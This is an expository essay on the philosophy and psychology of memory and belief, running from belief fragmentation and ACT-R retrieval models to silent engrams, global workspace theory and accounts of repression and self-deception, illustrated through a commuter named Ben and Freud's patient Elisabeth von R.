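Rydell and colleagues showed participants a photograph of a man named Bob and descriptions of things he had done. Participants guessed whether each action was typical of him and then found out whether they were right. Some learned this way that Bob was a good person, but just before each photograph, an unpleasant word flashed too briefly to read consciously. After many trials, these participants rated Bob positively, but their scores on an IAT about him were negative. For other participants, the descriptions were bad and the flashed words pleasant. The researchers then reversed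 both kinds of information, and the two attitudes changed in opposite directions. They concluded that people form explicit attitudes from what they consciously learn, and implicit ones from repeated pairings.

This result became some of the best-known evidence that the two kinds of attitude come from different processes. Heycke, Haaf and Stahl (2018) therefore repeated the experiment twice, registering their plans in advance. The implicit measures did not follow the flashed words in either replication.

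Researchers then tried twice more, in a registered replication also called *Of Two Minds*, with 593 people in four countries and three languages. They flashed the words for 13 to 27 milliseconds. They again found overwhelming evidence against a split between the two measures and concluded that the original effect is "replicably non-replicable".

We therefore have little reason to think that words people can't consciously see will build up a hidden dislike of someone they consciously like. But the replications don't show that there is only one store. Wilson and his colleagues had in mind attitudes that people had held for a long time, and a few minutes of flashed words are not much like the experiences of a childhood. Gawronski and Bodenhausen could also have explained the original result by saying that the flashed words affected people's associations and the descriptions affected which statements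 they accepted. The experiment was better suited to testing whether people learn in two ways than whether they store what they learn in two places. Still, without the original result, the case for a second store is much weaker, and the one-memory accounts have the advantage of assuming less.

### Dividing information by what a person can use it for

We can describe such cases as *fragmentation* without first deciding how many stores there are. On this view, a person can use a piece of information for some purposes and not for others. The standard example is David Lewis's inconsistent beliefs about Princeton. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how Lewis might have behaved. If you asked him on Nassau Street which way was north, he would point across the street. If you asked him on the train, he would point along the tracks. He would also tell you that the street and the tracks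 were parallel, so no consistent map of Princeton could guide all three answers.

The problem can arise without inconsistency. Egan describes Lucille, who has seen *The Sound of Music*. If someone asks her the name of the youngest von Trapp child, she hesitates and says she doesn't know, but if they ask whether it was Gretl, she says, "Yes, of course." Both answers depend on the same piece of information.

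Philosophers often model a belief with a single number for how confident the person is. A single number doesn't fit Lucille, who was already disposed to give both answers before anyone asked. To use made-up numbers, her first answer suggests that she is 20% confident that the name is Gretl, and her second suggests that she is 99% confident. She learned nothing between the questions that would justify the jump, and an average of the two numbers would fit neither answer.

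Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe a similar puzzle. Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", yet they can confirm at once that "dreamt" is one. They had already stored the word and its spelling, but they could use that information only to check a suggestion, not to come up with one.

Elga and Rayo's solution replaces the usual model's single body of information, I, with an *access table*. Each row lists a condition c, such as a question or a task, and I(c), the information the person can use in that condition. For the word puzzle, I(*think of a word ending in "mt"*) leaves out that "dreamt" is such a word, but I(*is "dreamt" such a word?*) includes it.

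A table for Ben might look like this, if we track two pieces of information:

| What Ben is doing | "The bridge is closed" | "My new route passes the dry cleaner" |
|---|---|---|
| Answering his spouse's question about the bridge | Accessible | Not accessible |
| Answering "Does your detour go past the dry cleaner?" | Accessible | Accessible |
| Deciding who will do which chores | Not accessible | Not accessible |
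| Turning out of the driveway | Not accessible | Not accessible |
| Looking at the closed bridge | Accessible | Not accessible |

The second row is a guess, but a likely one if Ben knows the neighborhood. The table also assumes he can work out the fact about the dry cleaner when someone asks, not that he has stored it as a separate belief. Elga and Rayo's approach lets us record what he can do with what he knows without deciding whether he has stored that fact separately.

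The third row is useful because habit can't easily explain it. Ben turns out of the driveway automatically, but dividing up the chores takes some thought. One of Egan's friends made the same kind of mistake when a thunderstorm cut off the power in the middle of a movie. The friend decided to check email instead, so they went upstairs and tried to turn on the computer. They knew that computers need electricity, but they made a deliberate plan without using that knowledge. Alief doesn't seem to explain this well, since a dead television doesn't give people an urge to go upstairs.

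### Norby's objection

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that fragments only redescribe what we wanted to explain. He imagines a man called Magellan who has Lewis's beliefs about streets, and asks what the fragments in Magellan's mind could be. Psychologists divide memory into systems, and the system for facts about animals may be separate from the one for facts about tools. But people can also fail to combine facts within one system. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of what they know about octopuses but not of anything they know about spiders. If fragments are whatever people use separately, then facts about octopuses and facts about spiders belong to different fragments, although the brain may store them in the same system.

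Someone could reply that fragments are just a useful model, however the brain realizes them. Norby argues that the model is then trivial:

1. Suppose we say that if you believe something, you will be disposed to act as if it is true whenever the fragment containing it is active.
2. For a fragment to be active is just for its beliefs to guide you, which includes your being disposed to act as if they are true.
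3. So all we have said is that when you are disposed to act as if something is true, you are disposed to act as if it is true.

We could avoid this by finding out what activates each belief, such as a particular cue. But then, Norby says, those discoveries would be the explanation, and we could stop talking about fragments.

He also tries a weaker claim, that if you believe something, you will act as if it is true in *some* circumstances. This would count some things as beliefs that aren't. Suppose you say, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." I know the tooth isn't gold, but I go along with it to keep the conversation moving. For a few minutes I act as if the tooth is gold, though I don't believe it.

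An access table partly answers the second problem because it specifies the circumstances. My table for the gold tooth would have very few rows in which I treat it as gold, and if you asked me directly what it was made of, I would say something else, whereas Ben treats the bridge as closed across many different questions. This doesn't give us an exact boundary between believing something and going along with it, but Schwitzgebel would say we shouldn't expect one. Egan wonders how different fragmentation is from in-between belief.

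The table doesn't help with the first problem. We filled in Ben's rows by looking at what he did, so they can't explain why he did it. To fill in a row for a trip from the gym tomorrow, we would first need to know how his surroundings affect his memory.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum treat fragments as a hypothesis about how the mind works, not just a way to describe what people believe. They propose that the mind stores information in separate structures, called fragments, that each fragment can have its own copy of the same belief, and that people usually update one fragment at a time. If two beliefs in the same fragment contradict each other, the mind tries to fix the conflict, but contradictory beliefs in different fragments can survive indefinitely.

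Bendaña and Mandelbaum draw some of their evidence from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In another room, the experimenter keeps ringing the bell without giving the dog any food, and it eventually stops salivating. When the dog goes back to the first room, it salivates at the bell again, and similar effects occur in people. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the dog stored the original association in a fragment that the second room never activated. They think this could also explain why people's implicit biases return soon after researchers reduce them. The researchers may have changed one copy of a bias and left the others alone.

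They also discuss an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994) in which people read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. According to the fifth message, cans of oil paint and gas cylinders were in the room where the fire started. The next message retracted this. Ten minutes later, 90% of the people who had read the retraction still mentioned these materials in their answers. One person wrote "Burning paint" when asked about the toxic fumes. Yet more than 90% remembered that there had been a correction when asked about corrections. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both messages and used different ones for different questions.

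In a third case, Vul and Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. Across the group, the average of a person's two guesses had a smaller error than either the first or the second guess alone, although averaging didn't help in every case. Suppose the right answer is 33% and someone guesses 25% and then 45%. The guesses are off by 8 and 12 points, but their average, 35%, is off by only 2. Averaging works best when the errors in the two guesses are independent, and it helped more when people waited three weeks before guessing again. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that the errors shouldn't be so independent if everyone used all their information both times.

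These findings are strong evidence that people don't always use everything they know, but weaker evidence that their beliefs are divided into fragments, because a single memory system that depends on cues could produce most of the same results. For example, the first room may remind the dog of food, and people may remember different facts about airports three weeks later. Some people in the fire experiment may also have mentioned the paint because they had to explain the fumes and nobody had given them another cause.

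Unlike other theorists, Bendaña and Mandelbaum claim that contradictory beliefs last only if they are in different fragments. To test this, we would need to know in advance which beliefs share a fragment. The people in the fire experiment read the claim and its retraction one after the other in the same sitting, so they seem to have had a good opportunity to store them together. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that even such a small change in time could have put the retraction in a new fragment. If a gap of one message is enough, it is hard to see what result would count against their theory.

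## How a stored attitude comes back to mind

Ben drives all the way to the river without thinking of the email. Then he sees the bridge and groans. A belief he has held since yesterday has just become conscious, and it isn't obvious what happened to it.

### Freud's two hypotheses

In *The Unconscious*, Freud asked whether the mind makes a second record of an idea when it becomes conscious, leaving the unconscious one where it was, or whether there is only one idea, which changes its state. He thought the first hypothesis was cruder but easier to work with, and that the second was more likely from the start.

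The evidence for two records came from psychoanalytic practice. Suppose an analyst works out which idea a patient has repressed and tells him. The patient can now remember hearing the idea, but at first he only rejects it again and is no better off. LacanOnline's *Reading 'The Unconscious'* (2010) recounts that Freud compared this to handing out menus in a famine. The patient seems to have the idea in two places, as a memory of the analyst's words and as an unconscious memory of the original experience. The repression lifts only when the two connect. But Freud himself objected that hearing about something is very different from having experienced it, even when the content is the same, so the patient may just have two different memories.

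However, Freud's account of repression seems to describe a single idea whose condition changes. According to the International Psychoanalytical Association's dictionary, he thought that a repressed idea loses the mental energy that the preconscious had invested in it but keeps its unconscious energy.

By the end of the paper, Freud had settled on a third answer. He held that an unconscious idea is only a "thing-presentation", which No Subject's *Thing-Presentation* defines as an investment of energy in memory images of the thing, or in more remote traces of them. A conscious idea combines the thing-presentation with the words for the thing. De Mijolla-Mellor's *Unconscious, The* quotes his view that thoughts far removed from perception can become conscious "only through being linked with the residues of perceptions of words".

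This explains the patient's case fairly well, since he had heard the words but hadn't yet connected them to the memory. It fits Ben less well, because he has had the words since he read the email and may groan before he puts anything into words. People also recall tunes and faces that they couldn't describe, though Freud could reply that these are closer to perception. More importantly, Freud's answer doesn't explain how seeing a bridge can bring back one memory out of thousands.

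### Completing a pattern

In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield described a network that can restore a whole memory from part of it without searching. Each unit has a value of 1 or −1 and is connected to every other unit. To update a unit, the network multiplies every other unit's value by the strength of its connection to that unit and adds up the results. The unit becomes 1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative.

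The network can represent Ben's bridge with four units, which stand for a steel arch, moving traffic, a river, and cars being able to cross. Each unit is 1 for yes or −1 for no. When Ben read the email, he pictured the bridge with no traffic on it, which is the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). To store this pattern, the network sets the connection between each pair of units to the product of their values. The arch's connection to the river is 1 because their values are the same, and its connection to "cars can cross" is −1 because their values are opposite.

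Now Ben arrives. He sees the arch, the river and no traffic, but he has been driving as if cars can cross, so the network starts at (1, −1, 1, 1). Unit 4 receives:

(−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) + (−1 × 1) = −3

It therefore flips to −1. The other three units receive 1, −1 and 1, so they don't change, and the network has restored the pattern from the email. Psychologists call this *pattern completion*.

Unit 4 only adds three numbers, so recall doesn't require an inner reader who understands the record. The same connections store the pattern and bring it back, so no separate process has to find it.

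While Ben is thinking of something else, the pattern exists only as six connection strengths. At the bridge, the strengths are unchanged, but the pattern also exists as activity. So the answer to Freud's question is that there is something new, as on the first hypothesis, but it isn't a copy of an idea that was already there in finished form.

The network can settle on the wrong pattern, and that state is just as stable as the right one. If two of the four units start out wrong, as in (1, −1, −1, 1), the network may restore the original pattern or end up at its exact opposite, depending on which unit updates first.

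A more serious problem is that the same connections also have to store Ben's ordinary drives, when there is traffic and cars can cross, as the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1). Suppose each drive adds this pattern once, and we hold the first three units at what Ben now sees. After *k* drives, unit 4 receives *k* − 3. After one or two drives the total is still negative, so the email determines the result. After four it is positive, and Ben would carry on toward a bridge he can see is empty. He has driven that way hundreds of times, so if memory simply added up experience, one email would hardly ever change the result. We need a better account of how repetition and present cues combine.

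### How easily a memory comes back

Anderson's theory of skill developed into ACT-R, a computer model of the mind in which repetition counts for less and less. It stores facts as separate items, so it is closer to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view of belief than to Hopfield's network. Each item has an activation, *A*:

A = B + ΣWS + noise

The base level, *B*, depends on how often and how recently the person has used the item:

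B = ln Σ t^(−0.5)

Each *t* is the time since one of those uses, and t^(−0.5) is 1 divided by the square root of *t*. Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of uses on every date adds only 0.69. The middle term is for cues, and each thing the person is attending to adds *W* × *S* to it, where *S* is how strongly that thing is associated with the item and *W* is its share of the person's attention.

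An item comes back if its activation, including the noise, is above a threshold, τ. If *A* now stands for activation without the noise, and *s* for the size of the noise, the probability of recall is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − A)/s))

*Run ACT-R Simulation*, an online version of the model, uses a default threshold of 0 and recommends noise between 0.2 and 0.8, so we can use a threshold of 0 and noise of 0.5.

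Suppose Ben knows that the garage at work takes only cash, and he used this fact 1, 10 and 100 days ago. Its base level is ln(1 + 0.32 + 0.1) = 0.35, which gives him a 67% chance of recalling it. He also heard 100 days ago that an underpass on his detour floods in heavy rain, and he hasn't thought of it since. The base level of this fact is ln 0.1 = −2.30, and his chance of recalling it is about 1%. If rain on the windshield adds 2.3, his chance rises to about 50%.

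If Ben is also going over a meeting in his head, the rain gets only half his attention. It then adds 1.15, and his chance falls to 9%. Anderson, Reder and Lebiere (1996), in *Working Memory*, report experiments that fit such a limit on attention. People had to remember a string of digits while solving an equation. When either task became harder, they did worse at the other, and most of their errors came from retrieving the wrong item.

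On the first morning, the base level of Ben's memory of the email is ln 1 = 0, so he has an even chance of remembering it. He thinks of the closure again whenever he reaches the bridge, and each of those occasions counts as another use. By the fifth morning, the base level is 1.17 and his chance of remembering is 91%. With these settings, he shouldn't keep making the same mistake all month.

ACT-R does allow for this, because the equation gives the chance of retrieving a memory once a rule triggers a retrieval. Ben's compiled rule for turning left at the church doesn't trigger one, so his belief could play no part in the drive even if he would almost certainly recall it when prompted.

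There is some reason to doubt the exact numbers. The theory treats activation as the logarithm of the odds that the person will need the memory. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider to the field, argues that the literature uses terms like "log odds" without proving that they apply, and that parts of the theory, such as the decay rate, change from source to source without explanation. The garage example shows why the first criticism matters. With the same history, the odds that Ben will need the fact are about 1.4 to 1 if we count time in days, but about 1 to 200 if we count in seconds. Lowering the threshold by 5.7 when we switch to seconds restores the same recall probabilities, so the equations can still predict which memories come back more easily, but we can't read the odds of needing a memory directly from its activation.

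### Stored but out of reach

In ACT-R, a person can store something and still be unable to recall it. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, showed that this is common. They played lists of up to 48 words to 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. Each category's name came before its words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon", and the students had to remember only the words. For the test, half of each class got a booklet with the category names, and the other half got one with numbered blank lines.

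On the list of 48 words from 48 categories, students whose booklets gave the category names recalled about 35 words, and the others recalled about 16. Both groups had heard the same recording, and nobody knew in advance which booklet they would get, so the students without the names must have stored many words they couldn't produce. Tulving and Pearlstone called information *available* if it is in memory and *accessible* if the person can retrieve it under the present conditions. An access table lists what is accessible under each set of conditions.

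Some students could have guessed "cannon" from "weapons" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone checked for such guessing on a list of 24 words from six categories, where the category names had helped much less. Students given the names wrote down an average of 3.1 more words, right or wrong, than the others. Judging by how often people think of the listed words when they hear the category, guessing would have produced only 0.16 extra correct words. The students got 1.7 more right.

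The category names helped students remember categories they would otherwise have missed entirely. When a category contained two or four words, students remembered an average of 2.32 words from each category they remembered at all, whether or not they could see the names. Perhaps something similar happens to Ben at the bridge, where one glance brings back the email, the month-long closure and the detour together.

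How well a cue works depends on what the person was thinking about when they stored the memory. In later experiments, people studied words beside other words that were only weakly related to them. At the test, these weak cues greatly helped people remember the words they had studied. A word's strongest everyday associate helped no more than having no cue if people hadn't seen it while studying. By this standard, the church where Ben turns left is a poor reminder of the closure, because the email didn't mention it.

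Accessibility can also vary when the test stays the same. In 1967, Tulving had people study a list and try to recall it three times in a row, and they recalled only about half of the words all three times. One failure to recall something is therefore weak evidence that the memory is gone. But if no cue works, we can't tell from behavior alone whether the memory is gone or nobody has found the right cue.

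### Silent memories in mice

In 2015, neuroscientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got around this problem in mice by directly activating the cells that store a memory, called its *engram*. According to *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms*, the biologist Richard Semon introduced the term in 1904 and proposed that a partial cue can reactivate an engram. The MIT team used mice whose neurons would start making a light-sensitive protein if they were active during a chosen period. The team could later switch those neurons on with blue light.

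The mice received foot shocks in a box. Right afterward, the researchers injected some of them with a drug that stops cells from making new proteins, which lasting memories normally require. When the mice returned to the box the next day, the untreated ones froze in fear and the drugged ones froze much less. A day later, the researchers put both groups in a different box and shone light on the labeled cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Both groups froze only while the light was on, and the drugged mice froze as much as the others. But when the drugged mice returned to the first box the next day, they still showed little fear.

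The light wasn't frightening in itself, because it didn't make mice freeze if they hadn't received shocks. It also didn't make mice freeze if the researchers had disrupted activity in part of the hippocampus during the shocks, which presumably kept the mice from forming the memory properly.

In the untreated mice, but not the drugged mice, the labeled cells had developed stronger connections with the cells that send them signals. In both groups, the labeled cells were especially likely to connect to labeled cells further along the pathway. The researchers suggested that this pattern of connections stores the memory and that the extra strength lets ordinary cues retrieve it. Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017) call an engram "silent" when it stores a memory that ordinary cues can't retrieve.

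Mice also forget much of their infancy naturally, without a drug injection. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, a 2023 study, researchers gave mice shocks at 17 days old and stimulated the labeled cells at 63 days old. The shocked mice froze again, but mice that had been in the same box without shocks did not.

These experiments are good evidence that a memory can survive even when natural cues no longer bring it back. They are weaker evidence about what the light does, because *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, a 2026 review, warns that the light also affects neurons outside the engram. And a mouse that freezes may be reacting to the old fear without consciously remembering the box.

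### How a retrieved memory becomes conscious

The same could be true of people. Juliet might retrieve a prejudice that affects how she grades an essay without noticing it. So even a complete theory of retrieval wouldn't explain why Ben is *aware* that the bridge is closed.

Global workspace theory is one attempt to explain this. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed a neural version. According to the theory, many specialized mechanisms work at the same time without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when the brain suddenly amplifies it (supporters call this *ignition*) and broadcasts it to many of these mechanisms at once. When this happens to Ben's memory of the closure, he can talk about it, plan around it and turn the car around, because the memory has reached the mechanisms that control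 speech, planning and steering.

Dehaene distinguishes two ways in which information can be in the brain without being conscious. *Preconscious* content is already active in the firing of neurons, strongly enough for the brain to broadcast it, but the person isn't attending to it. You may not notice a clock striking until the third stroke, and then realize that you had heard the first two. Other knowledge exists only in the connections between neurons, and the brain has to turn it into activity before it can broadcast it. While Ben watches his film, his belief about the bridge is probably in this second condition. (Freud's broader use of "preconscious" would cover it too.)

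Some of what the connections do may never become conscious. In the four-unit network, the pattern comes back, but the connection strengths that produced it don't appear in the pattern. Ben can become conscious of the fact that the bridge is closed, but not of how strongly "bridge" is connected to "closed" in his brain.

### The Cogitate test

The Cogitate consortium put the theory through an unusually strict test. Supporters of workspace theory and of a rival, integrated information theory, agreed in advance on what would count against each theory, and neutral researchers collected the data. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report showing 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They scanned most participants'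 brains from outside the head, but 34 were epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains.

If the workspace updates whenever the contents of consciousness change, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, should show a burst of activity soon after a picture appears and another after it disappears. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded to the pictures appearing, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The method seems to have been sensitive enough, because it detected such pairs at ten electrodes in visual areas. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, both earlier than the theory predicted.

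The prefrontal cortex also seemed to carry too little information. Using signals from electrodes there, a computer could tell faces from objects about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and more than 95% for electrodes toward the back of the brain. But Ferrante and colleagues found no prefrontal information about which face or object a person was seeing, and at best weak signs of which way it was facing. People were conscious of these details, so a workspace that broadcasts everything conscious should have included them.

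Some results fit the theory better. In an exploratory analysis, activity in areas that respond to faces or objects rose and fell with prefrontal activity at about the predicted time, although the measure the researchers had chosen in advance found no such link in that window. One of integrated information theory's central predictions also failed. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), a commentary on the test, notes that workspace theorists have since published their own interpretation of the data.

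The results seem to be strong evidence against the theory's account of what the prefrontal cortex does, but weaker evidence against broadcasting in general, which might depend more on other areas. They are also about seeing pictures, whereas Ben has to rebuild a memory. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test in non-human primates and mice, but we won't necessarily learn more about remembering from it.

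### Is anyone in the workspace?

Baars explained his theory by comparing consciousness to a theater, with a spotlight on the stage and an audience of unconscious specialists in the dark. No single specialist has to understand the play. The part that controls Ben's speech, for instance, doesn't need to be able to steer. This makes Baars's theater different from the Cartesian theater that Dennett warned about, although the two sound similar.

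The broadcast doesn't seem to need an agent either. As Ferrante and colleagues describe the theory, prefrontal neurons pass information on without adding any. Ignition could work much like Hopfield's network, where active units strengthen one another until the pattern settles. A workspace of this kind is a specialized mechanism, but it only makes information useful to many other mechanisms. Ben would then use all of these parts together to understand that the bridge is closed. Critics can still object that this explains how he uses the information, but not why being aware of it feels like anything.

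A mechanism that responds to cues can explain why Ben didn't remember the bridge was closed until he got there, without an inner agent that decides what enters the workspace. Such an agent would be a better explanation if Ben had some reason to keep the memory out, but it's hard to see what he could gain from driving to a closed bridge.

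## Whether keeping a belief unconscious takes a censor who knows it

Ben gains nothing by forgetting about the bridge, but Sigmund Freud thought that some of his patients had good reason not to know their own thoughts. In *Studies on Hysteria* (1895), written with Josef Breuer, Freud describes a young woman he calls Elisabeth von R., who came to him because pains in her legs made it hard to walk. Freud came to believe that as Elisabeth stood beside her dead sister's bed, she had suddenly thought that her brother-in-law was free again and she could be his wife. On Freud's account, she found this thought so unbearable that she had kept it out of her mind ever since.

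### Repression and resistance

Freud called this *repression*. In a 1915 paper, he wrote that its essence lies in "turning something away, and keeping it at a distance, from the conscious". In his view, the idea doesn't disappear, and the wish behind it keeps pushing for satisfaction and comes out in actions or symptoms that disguise it. *A Dispositional Account of Self-Deception* (Du Plessis, 2023) gives the example of someone with an illicit sexual desire who shoplifts things they don't need. Freud thought Elisabeth's leg pains were a disguise of this kind.

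Because the wish keeps pushing, something has to keep pushing back. Freud thought he saw this happen in treatment, and he called it *resistance*. When he asked Elisabeth what came to mind, she sometimes said nothing had, and later admitted that something had. When he told her his conclusion, she cried out, complained of terrible pain and said she wasn't capable of such wickedness.

In lectures during the First World War, Freud compared the unconscious to a large entrance hall that leads to a smaller drawing room, where consciousness resides. A watchman at the door inspects each idea before it can enter and turns away those he doesn't like. Freud admitted that the picture was crude. He also wrote of a "censorship" in the mind, and readers have called the watchman the censor.

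### Sartre's argument

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre asked who is resisting when a patient resists. It can't be the patient's conscious self, since she came to the doctor to find out what was wrong. It can't be the repressed wish, which is trying to get out. That leaves the censor, and Sartre argued that the censor can't do its job without knowing too much. In Elisabeth's case, the argument goes roughly like this:

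1. The censor stops some ideas and lets others through, so it must be able to tell them apart.
2. To do that, it must recognize the thought about the brother-in-law for what it is.
3. It must also recognize the thought as one to keep out, so it must know what it is doing.
4. Nobody can know something without being conscious of knowing it. In Sartre's words, "all knowing is consciousness of knowing".
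5. So the censor is conscious of the thought and of repressing it.
6. But the censor belongs to Elisabeth's mind, and she is supposed to be conscious of neither. The censor must therefore be conscious of the thought in order not to be conscious of it.

Step 6 describes self-deception, which the censor was supposed to explain. The censor would therefore be just as puzzling as Elisabeth. This problem differs from the regress in which every inner reader needs another, because it arises even if one censor is enough.

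The philosopher Jonathan Webber, whom Du Plessis quotes, argues that self-deception is hard to place in Freud's account of the mind. Freud divided the mind into a rational part, whose contents a person can put into words and reason with, and a part that works mechanically. Self-deception seems too intelligent for the mechanical part, but the person can't report it or reason about it, so it doesn't fit in the rational part either. Marraffa (2012), in *Remnants of Psychoanalysis*, similarly objects that psychoanalysis describes a whole person but presents this as a description of mechanisms.

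Step 4 is the easiest to reject, because Freud's whole theory is incompatible with it. If knowledge can be unconscious, the censor can know about the brother-in-law without contradiction. But something inside Elisabeth would still have to understand her thought, judge that it would upset her and decide to keep it from her. To do without an inner agent, we have to reject step 2 or step 3.

Sartre rejected the censor and proposed instead that the whole person deceives herself. He describes a woman on a first date who understands the man's intentions perfectly well. She doesn't want to decide yet how to respond, so she takes everything he says literally and thinks of his desire as admiration and respect. Sartre called this *bad faith*. No part of her has to hide anything from another part, but she also doesn't seem to have lost access to anything. Unlike Elisabeth as Freud describes her, she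 could probably have answered if a friend had asked what the man wanted.

### Dividing the mind into parts

Self-deception raises two puzzles, which philosophers call the static and the dynamic paradox. The static paradox is how a person can believe something and its opposite at the same time. The dynamic paradox is how a person's plan to deceive themselves could work, since they would know about it.

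Donald Davidson mainly addressed the first. He noted that one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it, as often happens between two people. If a gardener grows a beautiful flower to get her neighbor to come into the garden, her wish causes the neighbor to want a closer look, but it isn't the neighbor's reason for wanting one. Davidson thought that something similar can happen within one person, and he imagined a boundary in the mind wherever it does. Elisabeth's horror at the thought could likewise cause her to believe that she felt only sisterly affection, although horror is no evidence for that.

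In Davidson's account, the parts of the mind don't have to be agents. Marraffa quotes him as saying that the division is only "a metaphorical wall" between contradictory beliefs, and that we don't need two minds that act independently. But Davidson also compares the divided mind to a brain with a temporary, "self-inflicted" lobotomy, which leaves the second puzzle open. If Elisabeth put up the wall on purpose, she must have known what she was putting behind it; otherwise, we still need to know what put it there.

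David Pears assigned the censor's role to a subsystem, which forms around the wish for the irrational belief and is "organized like a person". The political theorist Jon Elster pointed out that this subsystem manipulates the rest of the mind efficiently and almost altruistically, and weighs different ways of giving the main system what it wants. He concluded that it must have some kind of consciousness. If Elster is right, Sartre's argument works against Pears. Mark Johnston, who called this kind of theory homuncularist, asked why the subsystem should want to deceive anyone. It presumably doesn't enjoy lying for its own sake, so it must have views about what is good for the person, which makes it even more like a second person.

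Lockie (2003), in *Depth psychology and self-deception*, accepts parts of this kind. In Lockie's version, one part of the mind has the desire, another contains the social norms that condemn it, and a third keeps the two apart. Lockie thinks Fodor and Dennett have already answered the objection that such parts are little people. But their answer works only for parts less capable than the whole person, and a part that understands Elisabeth's feelings, predicts her horror and chooses a disguise isn't obviously less capable than she is. Such a part could exist, but we would need evidence for it beyond the fact that she didn't know what she felt. Lockie offers some, including multiple personality and experiments in which hypnotized people seem to have a "hidden observer". Those cases are unusual, though, and Lockie also wants to explain everyday self-deception.

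### Biased evidence without a hidden belief

In *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), Alfred Mele argues that people deceive themselves when their desires bias how they treat the evidence and so lead them to a false belief, even though the evidence they have favors the opposite. He thinks that most self-deception involves neither contradictory beliefs nor an intention to deceive. People may explain away evidence against the belief, see support for it where there is none, notice only agreeable facts, or look only where they expect to find them. Elisabeth, for example, might notice how much she enjoys walking with her brother-in-law and conclude that she is fond of her whole family.

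Mele borrows from psychologists the idea that people test beliefs in a way that avoids the mistakes that would hurt them most. To use made-up numbers, suppose the harm to Elisabeth would be 9 if she wrongly thought she was in love with her brother-in-law, and 1 if she wrongly thought she wasn't. If the probability that she loves him is *P*, the expected harm is 9 × (1 − *P*) if she accepts the idea and *P* if she rejects it. Accepting it has the lower expected harm only if *P* is above 0.9. So even if everything she knows makes it 80% likely, she will go on believing that she doesn't love him. No part of her has to do this calculation, as long as she needs more evidence to believe the things she dreads.

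On this account, Elisabeth never formed the belief, so there was nothing for a censor to hide. That may well be true. According to her daughter, Elisabeth later said that Freud had tried to persuade her that she was in love with her brother-in-law, but that it wasn't really so. A Freudian could call this denial more resistance, but then it's hard to see what she could have said that would count against Freud's interpretation.

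But if the thought did flash through her mind at the deathbed, Mele's account doesn't explain how she stopped being aware of it. Lockie argues that the account covers some, but by no means all, cases of self-deception.

### Turning away without a plan

Johnston's account does explain what happened to the thought. In a 1988 essay, he compared the process to a *tropism*, such as a plant's turning toward the light. The benefit to the plant helps explain why plants turn, but no plant turns for a reason. Johnston suggested that, similarly, an anxious person tends to stop thinking about what makes them anxious, or to believe something more comforting. This habit persists because it lowers their anxiety, and nobody has to have that purpose in mind.

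The psychologist Simon Boag reaches a similar conclusion from Freud's own writings. He argues that the censor explains nothing, because the only evidence for it is the censoring it was supposed to explain. He also argues that Freud rejected the idea of several knowers in one mind. Freud wrote of split personalities that "the same consciousness turns to one or the other" of two groups of mental activities. Boag thinks repression can work with a single knower because knowing something is different from knowing that you know it. Repression then only has to stop you from knowing that you know, and anxiety could do this by inhibiting further thought.

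This directly denies step 4 and removes the contradiction from Sartre's argument. Whether it also removes the inner agent depends on whether anxiety can stop the right thought without anything in Elisabeth recognizing that thought.

Suppose that Elisabeth's thought at the deathbed connected four things (her brother-in-law, her sister's bed, his being free, and a wedding) and caused her 8 units of distress. Since then, each of the four has brought back 2 units whenever it comes up. A guest mentions seeing the brother-in-law at a wedding. That brings up two of the four, so Elisabeth feels 4 units of distress before she has any thought of marrying him. Her leg happens to hurt at that moment, her attention moves to the pain, and the distress disappears.

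The relief works as a reward, so the value of turning to her leg changes by the same rule as the cached value of Ben's route. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value moves halfway toward the reward of 4, from 0 to 2. If the same thing happens again, it rises to 3. If following the conversation is worth 2.5 to her, turning to her leg is now worth more, so she will do it as soon as this amount of distress comes up and will never get as far as thinking "I could be his wife".

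If only one of the four comes up, turning away brings a relief of 2, so the value of turning away can never rise above 2, and she keeps following the conversation. She can discuss her brother-in-law's business or go to a friend's wedding without trouble.

In this example, step 2 is false because detecting the thought takes only a partial match. Elisabeth responds to a sum of distress, which would be the same if the four things were a dog, a park, a bench and a bite. Step 3 is also false, because turning away has a high value only because it has brought relief, and nothing in her has to classify the thought as forbidden. That leaves no knowledge for a censor to hide. Elisabeth may not notice that she is avoiding anything, since a cached value doesn't include a reason and she feels only the pain in her leg.

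Lockie would object that this is too crude. According to theories of attention, the mind can do very little with information before a person attends to it. It can react to a loud bang or to the person's own name, but not interpret a conversation. Lockie imagines a man who has sex with men but thinks of himself as straight, and who turns away from every memory that suggests otherwise. Lockie argues that the man can do this reliably only if some part of him understands what each memory is evidence of.

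The objection depends on how reliable people's avoidance is. If it works by partial matches, it should make mistakes that a censor with understanding wouldn't. Elisabeth should become uneasy when someone talks about a stranger's wedding and a sickbed, although this has nothing to do with her. And she should have no defense against a reminder that shares none of the four features. Suppose someone gives her a puzzle about a family tree whose answer describes her own situation. If she turns away only after solving it, a partial match is enough to explain her reaction. But if she regularly lost interest in such puzzles just before she could have seen where they led, something in her would have to understand them first.

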